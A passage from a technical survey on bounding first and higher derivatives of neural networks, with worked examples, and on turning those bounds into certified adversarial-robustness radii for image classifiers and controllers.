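Restricting the inputs to the box does not improve the Hessian bound, because the box contains inputs where x1 + x2 = 0.658, and there the first unit's second derivative is largest in magnitude. Over all inputs, either eigenvalue of the Hessian could be positive or negative, but within the box the one along (1, 1) is negative, between −1.540 and −1.066, and the one along (1, −1) is positive, between 0.533 and 0.770.

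### Lost dependence

The derivative along x1 is m1 − 0.5 m2, where m1 and m2 are the two mask entries. Interval arithmetic bounds it between 0.177 and 0.598. The true range over the box is 0.242 to 0.522, so the interval is 50% too wide. Its upper end combines the pre-activations z1 = 0.3 and z2 = 0.7, which occur together only at the input (0.5, −0.2), outside the box. Interval arithmetic bounds each pre-activation separately and doesn't account for both depending on the same x1 and x2.

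Bounding the gradient's entries separately also widens the result when terms should cancel between them. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Both entries are positive here, so the sum is (m1 − 0.5 m2) + (m1 + 0.5 m2) = 2 m1, which is at most 1.830. Adding the upper ends of the two entries' intervals gives 1.971, because the first is computed with the lowest value of m2 and the second with the highest.

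In deeper networks, the loss accumulates. Each layer multiplies intervals that are already too wide, and the Hessian recursion uses every mask twice.

### Fixing masks recursively

RecurJac reduces this loss for first derivatives. It propagates lower and upper bounds on each entry of the Jacobian backward from the output. At each activation function, it uses the range of σ' over the pre-activation's interval. Any method that bounds the layers' values can provide this interval.

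RecurJac improves the multiplication step. If a unit's influence on the output has the same sign throughout the region, the sign of its weight determines which end of its slope range is the worst case. RecurJac fixes the slope at that end and merges the weight matrices on either side of the unit, which leaves a shallower network to bound.

For h(x) = tanh(f(x)) over the same box, the slope of the last unit lies between 0.816 and 1. Plain interval multiplication bounds the influence of the two lower units separately, so it can use two different values for this shared slope. This gives a range of 0.060 to 0.656 for the derivative along x1. Because the first unit's influence is always positive and the second's always negative, we can fix their slopes accordingly, which leaves the last unit's slope times a number between 0.177 and 0.598. The range shrinks to 0.145 to 0.598. The true range is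 0.211 to 0.520, and the remaining error comes from treating z1 and z2 as independent.

For a network with H layers, Zhang and colleagues report that RecurJac takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip, an earlier layer-by-layer method for ReLU networks. They found that its local Lipschitz constants were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from the best non-recursive method, and that Fast-Lip gives useful robustness bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers. RecurJac assumes that the activation function's slope is never negative, so it covers ReLU, tanh and sigmoid but not GELU or Swish.

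If the interval bounding any one entry of the gradient excludes zero, it also proves that the region contains no stationary point, meaning an input where the gradient is zero. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the radius over which they could prove this shrank steadily as networks got deeper.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs explicitly. It writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise symbols ε, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. In the running example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ and x2 = 0.1ε₂, so

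z1 = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂

z2 = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂

Affine layers are exact. A nonlinear function becomes a straight line plus a new symbol for the largest deviation from that line. Over the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the slope of tanh stays within 0.006 of a suitable line, which gives

m1 = 0.781 − 0.070ε₁ − 0.070ε₂ + 0.006ε₃

m2 = 0.781 − 0.070ε₁ + 0.070ε₂ + 0.006ε₄

Subtracting 0.5 m2 from m1 combines the shared terms before the worst case is taken. The result is 0.390 − 0.035ε₁ − 0.105ε₂ + 0.006ε₃ − 0.003ε₄, which lies between 0.241 and 0.540, a range only 6% wider than the true range. Multiplying two zonotopes keeps the constant and linear terms and uses one new symbol to cover all products of symbols.

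*A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applies these rules to derivatives of any order. The method rewrites the network as a program that computes all the derivatives in forward mode, using only simple operations. Any method that bounds such operations, including intervals and zonotopes, can then run on this program. The program reuses lower-order results when computing higher-order ones, so zonotopes can track how a second derivative depends on a first.

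In case studies on explaining a neural network's predictions, zonotopes were up to 4.76 times as precise as intervals for first derivatives and up to 6.98 times as precise for second derivatives. Laurel and colleagues also bounded how fast a classifier's output changes under a semantic perturbation, which alters an image as a whole instead of pixel by pixel. These bounds were up to 11,850 times as precise as those from an earlier interval tool.

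Zonotopes can still give loose bounds over a large region. Laurel and colleagues work through a network with two softplus units and two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The true range of one mixed second derivative is 0.144 to 0.177. Their zonotope gives a range of about 0.08 to 0.26, compared with 0.07 to 0.30 for interval arithmetic on the same program.

Most of the excess comes from how the program bounds the second derivative of softplus, which is s(1 − s), where s is the first derivative. The program multiplies the ranges of s and 1 − s as if the two factors varied independently. Using the exact range of the second derivative over each pre-activation interval, and plain intervals for everything else, gives a range of 0.134 to 0.177. A better rule for the activation function can therefore tighten the bounds more than a better way of tracking dependence.

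The number of symbols to track grows with the network, because every nonlinear operation adds one that later quantities may have to include. The second-order version also handles only two input directions at a time, so computing a full Hessian takes a separate run for each pair of inputs.

### Linear bounds

Another way to keep the dependence is to bound each derivative below and above by linear functions of the input. The two bounds can have different slopes, unlike in a zonotope.

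*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses linear bounds to check safety conditions for control systems such as robots. A control barrier function is positive or zero only at safe states, and its gradient must satisfy a condition ensuring that some allowed control action can keep the system in safe states. If a neural network represents this function, checking these conditions requires bounds on the network's output and gradient over whole regions of states.

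At an activation function, Vertovec and colleagues bound σ' above and below by straight lines over the range of the pre-activation. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers produces products of two varying quantities, which are not linear. For p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, the product (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

The upper limits p₁ and q₁ give a similar lower bound on pq, and combining the upper limit of one factor with the lower limit of the other gives upper bounds. These bounds are called McCormick relaxations. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the method can adjust the weights to tighten the result.

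When s lies between 0.5 and 0.8, McCormick bounds on the product s(1 − s) are tighter than those from interval multiplication. Interval multiplication gives 0.1 to 0.4. With p = s and q = 1 − s, the McCormick bounds are 0.4 − 0.3s from below and 0.25 from above. Over the whole range of s, they give 0.16 to 0.25, which is the product's exact range.

Linear bounds take more computation than intervals because each derivative has a coefficient for every unit in a layer. For one output and layers of n units, multiplying these coefficients through a layer takes on the order of n³ multiplications instead of n². But a graphics card can process many regions at once. Vertovec and colleagues verified larger networks than the best existing methods based on satisfiability solvers, which work with the exact nonlinear conditions.

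∂-CROWN, from 2023, extends CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs by linear functions, to first and second derivatives. It checks networks trained to solve differential equations by bounding the largest residual over a continuous region. The residual is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation, and it usually contains second derivatives. McCormick relaxations can also replace the products in the second-order chain rule with linear bounds. Vertovec and colleagues use the same relaxation but write their bounds in terms of the pre-activations, which avoids a forward pass that ∂-CROWN needs.

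### Taylor polynomials with an interval remainder

Many applications need a bound on the error of a Taylor prediction, not on a derivative at every point. AutoBound (Streeter and Dillon, 2022) computes such error bounds directly. It propagates a Taylor polynomial whose highest-degree coefficient is an interval, chosen so that the polynomial encloses the function throughout the region.

At an activation function, AutoBound substitutes the incoming polynomial into a similar enclosure of σ. It multiplies polynomials as usual. In both cases, it uses the size of the region to bound the terms above the chosen degree and absorbs them into the interval coefficient. Along one direction, this takes about as much computation as propagating a jet. With several inputs, the interval coefficient has as many entries as a full derivative tensor, so high orders are practical only for few inputs.

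Consider a step t of up to 0.5 along x1 from (0.5, 0) in the running example. With the tightest possible enclosure of each tanh unit, the second-order result is

f ∈ 0.231 + 0.393t + [−0.196, −0.174] t²

At t = 0.5, the output is therefore between 0.379 and 0.384, so the linear prediction of 0.428 must be too high by 0.044 to 0.049. The true value is 0.381. The global curvature constant only limits this error to at most 0.192 in either direction.

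### Derivatives up to order four

*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) bounds derivatives of any order for tanh networks of any depth, and its code covers orders one to four. For each derivative at each layer, the method stores the exact value at the centre of a box of inputs and a limit on how far the derivative can differ from that value within the box.

An affine layer multiplies the central values by W and the limits by |W|. At a tanh unit, the method expands the derivatives of tanh around the central pre-activation, using exact formulas up to the sixth derivative. The remainder relies on the inequality

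|tanh^(n)(z)| ≤ 2^(n+1) n! e^(−2|z|)

so it is small for saturated units. Faà di Bruno's formula then combines these derivatives into products. If the factors ξ_i of a product can each move by up to E_i from their central values c_i, the product can move by at most

Π(|c_i| + E_i) − Π|c_i|

This rule treats the factors as independent, and |W| removes any cancellation between units. In the running example, even with the exact variation of the slopes, the derivative along x1 would range from 0.166 to 0.621, slightly wider than the plain interval. The method's advantage is that it reaches order four with simple operations. It gets its precision from very small boxes.

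Haugen and colleagues use it to check neural network solutions of the heat and wave equations by finding a guaranteed bound on the L² norm of the residual. Within each small box, they replace the residual with its linear approximation and bound the error using the residual's second derivatives. The residual already contains second derivatives of the network, so this requires the network's fourth derivatives.

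Error bounds based on higher-order derivatives can be much tighter. For one error term with a single input and 500 cells, a bound based on first derivatives was 44 times the estimated size of the error, while a bound based on second derivatives exceeded the estimate by only 5%.

The next table compares the guaranteed bound on the residual with a numerical estimate of it:

| Equation | Inputs | Hidden layers | Cells | Bound exceeds estimate by |
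|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 | 2 of 128 units | 250,000 | 0.2% |
| Heat | 3 | 3 of 128 units | 67.5 million | 1.5% |
| Heat | 4 | 4 of 128 units | 500 million, some split further | 89% |
| Wave | 2 | 2 of 256 units | 250,000 | 0.7% |
| Wave | 3 | 3 of 256 units | 67.5 million | 4.8% |
| Wave | 4 | 3 of 256 units | 1 billion | 257% |

These percentages do not measure how tight the derivative bounds are. The error in each cell is proportional to the derivative bound times the square of the cell's width, so a very loose derivative bound can still give a tight result if the cells are small enough.

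Even these modest networks require considerable computation. A function of four inputs has 70 distinct derivatives up to order four, counting the function itself, and each needs one pass for its central value and one for its limit. For the last network in the table, this comes to about 19 million multiplications per cell, or 2 × 10¹⁶ in total.

### Splitting the region

Any of these methods becomes more precise on smaller regions. One can therefore split a box, as LipBaB does for ReLU networks, and keep the lowest and highest bounds found on the parts. For the derivative along x1 in the running example, the table shows how much wider the result is than the true range, which has a width of 0.280:

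| Number of boxes | Intervals | Excess width | Zonotopes | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 to 0.598 | 0.140 | 0.241 to 0.540 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.207 to 0.559 | 0.072 | 0.242 to 0.528 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.224 to 0.540 | 0.036 | 0.242 to 0.524 | 0.002 |

Halving the sides of the boxes halves the excess for intervals. For zonotopes, it eventually divides the excess by four, because the deviation of a smooth curve from a straight line shrinks with the square of the interval's width. Intervals would need about 6,000 boxes to match the precision of zonotopes with 16. Keeping track of dependence takes more computation per box but can save far more by reducing the number of boxes.

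Splitting every box equally wastes computation where the bounds are already tight. Gründler and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on integrals of a network and its derivatives, and in each round they split only the boxes with the largest errors, choosing enough of them to account for a fixed share of the total error. If that share is half, and splitting a box halves its error, each round reduces the total error by a quarter.

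Gründler and colleagues tested this on tanh networks with either three hidden layers of 32 units or one hidden layer of 200 units. They trained 100 networks of each kind to reproduce a function of one input with a narrow peak. The initial gap between the upper and lower bounds was about ten times as large for the deeper networks. The gap then shrank geometrically for both kinds, dropping steeply at first as the method concentrated on the peak. With two inputs, they had to penalise large weights when training the deeper network, because it otherwise developed spikes with very large derivatives.

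Vertovec and colleagues also refine their regions adaptively, using triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of boxes. A control system often has only a few state variables, which keeps the number of regions manageable.

With d inputs, halving every side of a box produces 2^d smaller boxes. Haugen and colleagues' largest problems have four inputs, so each such split produces 16 boxes. For digit images the number is unmanageable, as is the number of samples needed to cover a region. Tracking dependence makes the error fall faster but does not remove this exponential growth. Splitting is practical for images if a few parameters, such as brightness or contrast, describe every change of interest. The region then has one dimension per parameter, and the guarantee covers only changes that those parameters describe.

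## Turning derivative bounds into robustness certificates

Derivative bounds limit how far a margin can fall as the input moves, so they give certified radii. For a margin f, let γ be its value at the input and b the length of its gradient there. Let K be its Lipschitz constant, C its curvature constant, and Q the Lipschitz constant of its Hessian.

### Radii from Taylor's theorem

Over a distance ε, the Lipschitz constant alone limits the fall to Kε and gives the radius

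r0 = γ / K

If we also know the gradient at the input, Taylor's theorem splits the fall into two parts. The gradient term contributes at most bε, and the error of the linear prediction is at most ½Cε². The margin is therefore at least γ − bε − ½Cε², which reaches zero at

r1 = (√(b² + 2Cγ) − b) / C

Entesari and colleagues derive this closed form. Second-order CLEVER uses the same formula with an estimate in place of C.

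The Hessian at the input adds one more term. Let h be the size of its most negative eigenvalue, or zero if it has none. The Hessian term lowers the margin by at most ½hε², and the error of the quadratic prediction is at most Qε³/6. The radius r2 is the positive solution of

γ − bε − ½hε² − Qε³/6 = 0

The left side falls as ε grows, so there is exactly one such solution, and bisection finds it. Entesari and Fazlyab use this bound in HITAB, stating it as an upper limit on a network's output. Applying their result to −f gives the version for margins.

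A classifier with many classes has one margin per rival class. The certified radius is the smallest of the radii for the individual rivals.

### When a higher order helps

HITAB comes with a condition for each step up in order. At distance ε, the bound that uses the gradient is at least as tight as the Lipschitz bound if

ε ≤ 2(K − b) / C

and the bound that uses the Hessian is at least as tight as the one that stops at the gradient if

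ε ≤ 3(C − h) / Q

Neither limit can be negative, because b never exceeds K and h never exceeds C. The certificate depends on whether the condition holds at the distance where the margin bound reaches zero.

In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2), the constants are K = 1.581, C = 1.540 and Q = 5.657. The table compares two inputs:

| Quantity | At (0.5, 0) | At (0.1, 0.1) |
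|---|---|---|
| Margin γ | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| Gradient length b | 1.243 | 1.532 |
| Negative curvature h | 1.454 | 0.759 |
| Gradient beats Lipschitz constant up to | 0.439 | 0.064 |
| Hessian beats gradient up to | 0.046 | 0.414 |
| r0, Lipschitz constant only | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| r1, with gradient | 0.168 | 0.121 |
| r2, with gradient and Hessian | 0.166 | 0.124 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.174 | 0.127 |

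At (0.5, 0), the gradient norm is well below the Lipschitz constant, so using it increases the radius. Also using the Hessian doesn't increase the radius further, because the network curves downward there almost as strongly as C allows, and the cubic error term outweighs the small gain from using the actual curvature. At (0.1, 0.1), the gradient norm is 97% of the Lipschitz constant, so using it helps very little, and the plain Lipschitz radius is the largest of the three.

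A higher-order bound is therefore not always better. Entesari and Fazlyab compute all three bounds and keep the best, which takes almost no extra computation because the highest-order bound already requires most of the same quantities.

The radius r2 is also conservative because its derivation assumes that the gradient and Hessian terms are at their worst in the same direction. Minimising their sum raises r2 at (0.5, 0) from 0.166 to 0.169, slightly above r1. On a sphere of fixed radius the cubic term is constant, so an eigendecomposition of the Hessian is enough to minimise the remaining quadratic, although Entesari and Fazlyab call the joint problem generally intractable. They tried tighter numerical procedures and found the gains modest for the extra computation.

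Local constants can also increase the certified radius, as long as the new radius stays within the region where they hold. Within 0.13 of (0.1, 0.1), the curvature constant falls to 1.27 and r1 rises from 0.121 to 0.123, which is valid because it is less than 0.13. On two-layer sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, Singla and Feizi report that local curvature bounds raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.58 after ordinary training, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 after training that penalised curvature.

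For ℓ∞ perturbations, HITAB keeps its ℓ2 constants and converts the bounds. A perturbation that changes each of n inputs by at most ε can have Euclidean length up to ε√n, so the curvature term becomes ½Cnε². The gradient term needs no conversion. At (0.5, 0), the gradient-based ℓ∞ radius is 0.130, close to the true distance of 0.132, while the converted Lipschitz radius is 0.103. For a digit image, √n is 28, so the conversion can shrink the certified radius far more.

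### The dual certificate

The radius r1 uses the gradient at the input only. Singla and Feizi use gradients at other points as well, by searching for the nearest point x where the margin is zero. They add the margin to the squared distance from the input x0, with a multiplier η:

d(η) = min over x of ½‖x − x0‖² + η f(x)

f is zero at the nearest boundary point, so d(η) can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Any η with a positive d(η) therefore gives a certified radius of √(2d(η)), and the η that maximizes d(η) gives the largest one.

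The minimum over x is hard to find because a network's margin is not a convex function, so gradient descent could stop at a local minimum. The curvature constant C rules this out for η between 0 and 1/C. The Hessian of the expression is I + ηH, and no eigenvalue of H is below −C, so for these values of η the expression is convex in x and every local minimum is global. Singla and Feizi's program tries 30 values of η by bisection and takes up to 20 descent steps for each.

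If the minimising point lies on the boundary, the certificate equals the true distance. To see when this happens, let D be the distance to the nearest boundary point. The line from the input to that point is parallel to the gradient there, and the matching multiplier is D divided by the gradient's length. It lies in the allowed range if

C × D ≤ length of the gradient at the nearest boundary point

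In the running example at (0.5, 0), the multiplier is 0.123, which is below the limit 1/C ≈ 0.650, so the dual certificate is exact and gives 0.174. It is also exact at (0.1, 0.1).

With the same curvature constant, the best dual value gives a radius at least as large as r1. Replacing f in d(η) with the lower bound γ − bε − ½Cε² and choosing the best η gives r1, and using the true f can only raise the result. Computing the dual value takes up to 600 gradient computations, while r1 takes one.

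Stopping the descent early overestimates d(η), so the computed value may not be a valid lower bound. When η < 1/C, subtracting ‖g‖²/(2(1 − ηC)) from that value gives a valid lower bound, where g is the gradient at the last step.

We can use a similar argument to find the worst perturbation within a given radius ρ. The sum of the margin and ½η(‖x − x0‖² − ρ²) is convex when η is at least C. If the minimum of this sum lies exactly at distance ρ from x0, no perturbation of length ρ or less lowers the margin further. Singla and Feizi use the points found this way as training examples and add a penalty on the curvature bound, a combination they call curvature-based robust training.

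### Early results on handwritten digits

Both duals depend on a small curvature constant, and ordinary training does not produce one. Singla and Feizi counted how often their solutions were provably exact on MNIST, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer:

| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Worst perturbation within 0.5 exact | Distance to boundary exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
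| 2 | no | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | yes | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | no | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | yes | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | no | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | yes | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

They also compared the average certified radius with that of CROWN, whose linear bounds need no curvature constant. The penalty in this comparison was weaker:

| Layers | Ordinary training, CROWN | Ordinary training, curvature | With penalty, CROWN | With penalty, curvature |
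|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.485 | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.069 | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.406 | 1.053 |

On the four-layer network trained without the curvature penalty, CROWN's average radius is about 40 times that of the curvature certificate. With a curvature bound C of about 340,000, the certificate's radius r1 is close to √(2γ/C), where γ is the margin, so a margin of 5 would give a radius of about 0.005. With the penalty, the curvature certificate's radius is more than twice CROWN's at every depth, and the four-layer network loses only about one percentage point of accuracy.

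Singla and Feizi's main result in 2020 was for softplus networks with curvature-based robust training, at a radius of 1.58. Their two-layer network classified 98.68% of test images correctly, and they certified 69.79% at that radius. They certified 57.78% with three layers and 53.19% with four. The best certified result from two rival training methods, which bound the outputs layer by layer, was just under 45% at each depth, with accuracies of about 90% or less. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, Singla and Feizi's lead was much smaller, at 5.8 percentage points with two layers and 1.5 with four.

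Certified accuracy fell as the networks got deeper. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow, fully connected networks do poorly on it.

### Attack certificates

Curvature also limits how much the margin can exceed its linear prediction. Moving a distance ε directly against the gradient leaves a margin of at most γ − bε + ½Cε², so the class provably changes just beyond

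(b − √(b² − 2Cγ)) / C

Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate. It exists only if b² is at least 2Cγ; otherwise the margin might curve upward quickly enough to stay positive. At (0.5, 0) in the running example, the attack certificate is 0.214, so the distance to the boundary is between 0.168 and 0.214.

The formula also gives the direction of the attack, and running the network along that direction is more informative. In the example, the margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.175, which is a tighter upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary than the certificate gives.

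The same is true of the paper's own experiment on CIFAR-10. The network was 56.19% accurate, and Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of the test images as robust at a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141. Attack certificates proved that another 645 of the 10,000 images were not robust, so they concluded that the true robust accuracy was between 47.16% and 49.74%. But an ordinary gradient-based attack had already reduced accuracy to 48.46%. A successful attack also proves that an image is not robust, so the range was already 47.16% to 48.46%, and the attack certificates did not narrow it.

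### Certified accuracy on colour images

Entesari and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on their compositional curvature bound. They compared them with CRM, which trains for large margins and a small Lipschitz constant, and with SLL, which builds networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The table gives the percentage of test images that are both correct and certified at each radius:

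| Network | Training | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | CRM | 58.6 | 36.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | curvature penalty | 61.2 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| 6 dense layers | CRM | 60.6 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| 6 dense layers | curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 29.2 |
| Small network, Lipschitz constant 1 | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
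| Small network, Lipschitz constant 1 | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

The largest gains are over CRM, but the curvature-trained networks also used a modified loss function, which may explain part of the difference. Adding the penalty to SLL raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 5.1 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 points.

All of these networks have at most 4 million parameters. The best certified accuracies from 2025 and 2026 come from much larger networks, certified using only a Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network from operations that cannot lengthen a perturbation. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and it combines neighbouring image positions by shifting channels instead of using convolutions. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

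The vector of scores then has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 and takes a single forward pass. Hu and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results, including those for BRONet, the strongest earlier network of this type, from 2025:

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
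|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, a version with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Another version, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

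At each of the three CIFAR-10 radii, the best LipNeXt result is more than 24 points above the best curvature result. Network size explains much of this gap. At 36/255, an SLL network with 236 million parameters certifies 64.8%, while the one with 1 million certifies 45.0%. No curvature-penalised network in this comparison is of similar size to the larger models, so the experiments do not show how well one would do.

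Curvature will probably help less in networks like LipNeXt. Gradient information helps only if b, the size of the gradient at the input, is well below the Lipschitz constant K. LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices and slopes of ±1 keep most gradients from shrinking, so b tends to stay close to K. Its absolute-value function also has a kink at zero, so using r1 would require a smooth replacement.

### Errors in the constants

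Power iteration can underestimate layer norms, which can make a certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

Tobler and colleagues formally checked GloRo, an older Lipschitz-based method, and found flaws in its reference code that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than those certificates allow.

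Curvature certificates use the same layer norms but are more sensitive to errors in them, because the curvature bound squares them. Underestimating each of three norms by 1% lowers the square of their product by about 6%. Low-precision arithmetic is another source of error. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, whose certificate depends on matrices staying orthogonal throughout training.

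### Certificates inside a search

A branch-and-bound search repeatedly splits a region and computes a bound for each part. A tighter bound reduces the number of parts but may take longer to compute.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB in such a search with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. A tanh network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units controlled it, after learning to imitate a conventional controller that avoids two obstacles. The task was to enclose all the states that the drone could reach in ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The comparison method used the gradient and local curvature bounds:

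| Tolerance | Method | Parts examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | gradient and curvature | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | gradient and curvature | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, HITAB was about three times as fast as the comparison method. At the tighter one, the two differed by 24 seconds, which is less than the variation between runs. HITAB took 2.6 times as long per part at the looser tolerance and 3.6 times as long at the tighter one, because it computes a full Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for every part.

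The reduction in the number of parts also fell, from a factor of 7.6 to 3.7. This is surprising, since a cubic error term should help most in small regions. One likely reason is that local curvature bounds get tighter as the parts shrink, which reduces the simpler method's disadvantage. HITAB also maximises the gradient and Hessian terms separately, which leaves an error that is still quadratic in the size of the part.

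*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which applies branch and bound without using derivatives of the whole network. It bounds each layer by linear functions and splits the range of a unit's pre-activation instead of the input region. Because a smooth activation function has no kink at which to split, GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. To choose which unit to split, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound.

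Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1/255. They first removed the images that simple linear bounds could verify and those that an attack could break, and kept 100 of the rest for each network. With four layers of 100 units and a limit of 300 seconds per image, the numbers verified were:

| Activation function | Optimised linear bounds, no splitting | GenBaB |
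|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 28 | 58 |
| tanh | 25 | 49 |
| sine | 4 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 82 |

On networks with 500 units per layer, GenBaB verified 24 images with sigmoid activations, 22 with sine and 39 with GELU. It also handles multiplication and division, so it works on transformers. On a vision transformer with two layers and three attention heads, it verified 65 of the 72 images left after filtering.

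These counts are not certified accuracies, and Entesari and Fazlyab did not compare HITAB with GenBaB. A rough comparison is possible on MNIST, because an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 for a 784-pixel image covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.5/28 ≈ 0.018. Singla and Feizi certified about 90% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for a four-layer sigmoid network trained with a curvature penalty. For a six-layer sigmoid network with 100 units per layer, GenBaB verified 71 of 100 images at a smaller ℓ∞ limit of 0.015, and an attack showed that no method could verify more than 93.

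Training with a curvature penalty makes a network easy to certify with a simple formula. GenBaB's search can verify networks that were not trained to have small derivative bounds, so this kind of search is the better choice for an existing smooth network with a large curvature constant.

### Derivatives of a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each coordinate, and the most common class has probability p. The standard certified ℓ2 radius is then s Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

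Brau and colleagues explain that this is another Lipschitz certificate. For any underlying classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance. The radius is the value of Φ⁻¹(p) at the input divided by 1/s.

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues added derivative information to the certificate. They consider every classifier consistent with the observed probability and its observed gradient. An input is safe if the winning class keeps a probability above one half under all of these classifiers. Each additional known derivative rules out some of them, so the certified region can grow but not shrink.

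If only p is known, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. For p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the gradient of the probability at the input has length 0.35 for this classifier, so a smaller measured gradient rules it out.

For example, suppose the gradient is zero. The worst remaining classifier makes its errors on two opposite sides of the input, each with probability 5%. Moving toward one side lowers the winning class's probability to one half at a distance of 0.82, so the radius grows by 28%. The formula for r1 gives only 0.64 when we use the zero gradient and the general curvature limit for smoothed probabilities, about 0.48/s². This radius is smaller because a single curvature constant contains much less information than the full set of compatible classifiers.

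The size of the gain depends on the direction of the perturbation. The certified distance is shortest directly against the gradient and does not decrease as the perturbation turns away from that direction. A general ℓ2 radius is limited by this shortest distance, so Mohapatra and colleagues found only small improvements for it. They found much larger improvements for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations of a single colour channel, which often cannot point directly against the gradient.

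They also prove that a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series everywhere. Knowing all the derivatives at one input would therefore determine the entire region in which the winning class keeps a probability above one half. Earlier results showed that smoothing can't certify large ℓ∞ radii for high-dimensional inputs, but those results apply only to certificates based on the probability alone.

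In practice, a program has to estimate the derivatives from noisy samples. Simple averaging takes too many samples even for the gradient, so Mohapatra and colleagues designed more efficient estimators and used no derivatives beyond the first. The method needs only the network's predicted classes and also works for ReLU networks, but its certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

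## Whether lower curvature makes networks and explanations more robust

Penalising curvature during training raises certified accuracy, but part of that gain could come from tighter certificates rather than from networks that are harder to fool. Attacks provide a separate test. The share of images a network classifies correctly under attack is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that limit.

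### The case for lower curvature

The main argument for lower curvature comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that the loss curves most strongly in adversarial directions, that adversarial training reduces this curvature, and that the network becomes robust because of this reduction. If they are right, lowering the curvature directly should also improve robustness.

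For the first premise, they measured the alignment between the loss gradient and the Hessian's leading eigenvector on CIFAR-10. The average cosine was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. After training on adversarial examples, it was 0.90. Some of this alignment comes from the softmax rather than the network. In a ReLU network with two classes and margin f, the loss Hessian is p(1 − p) ∇f ∇fᵀ, so the loss curves only along its gradient.

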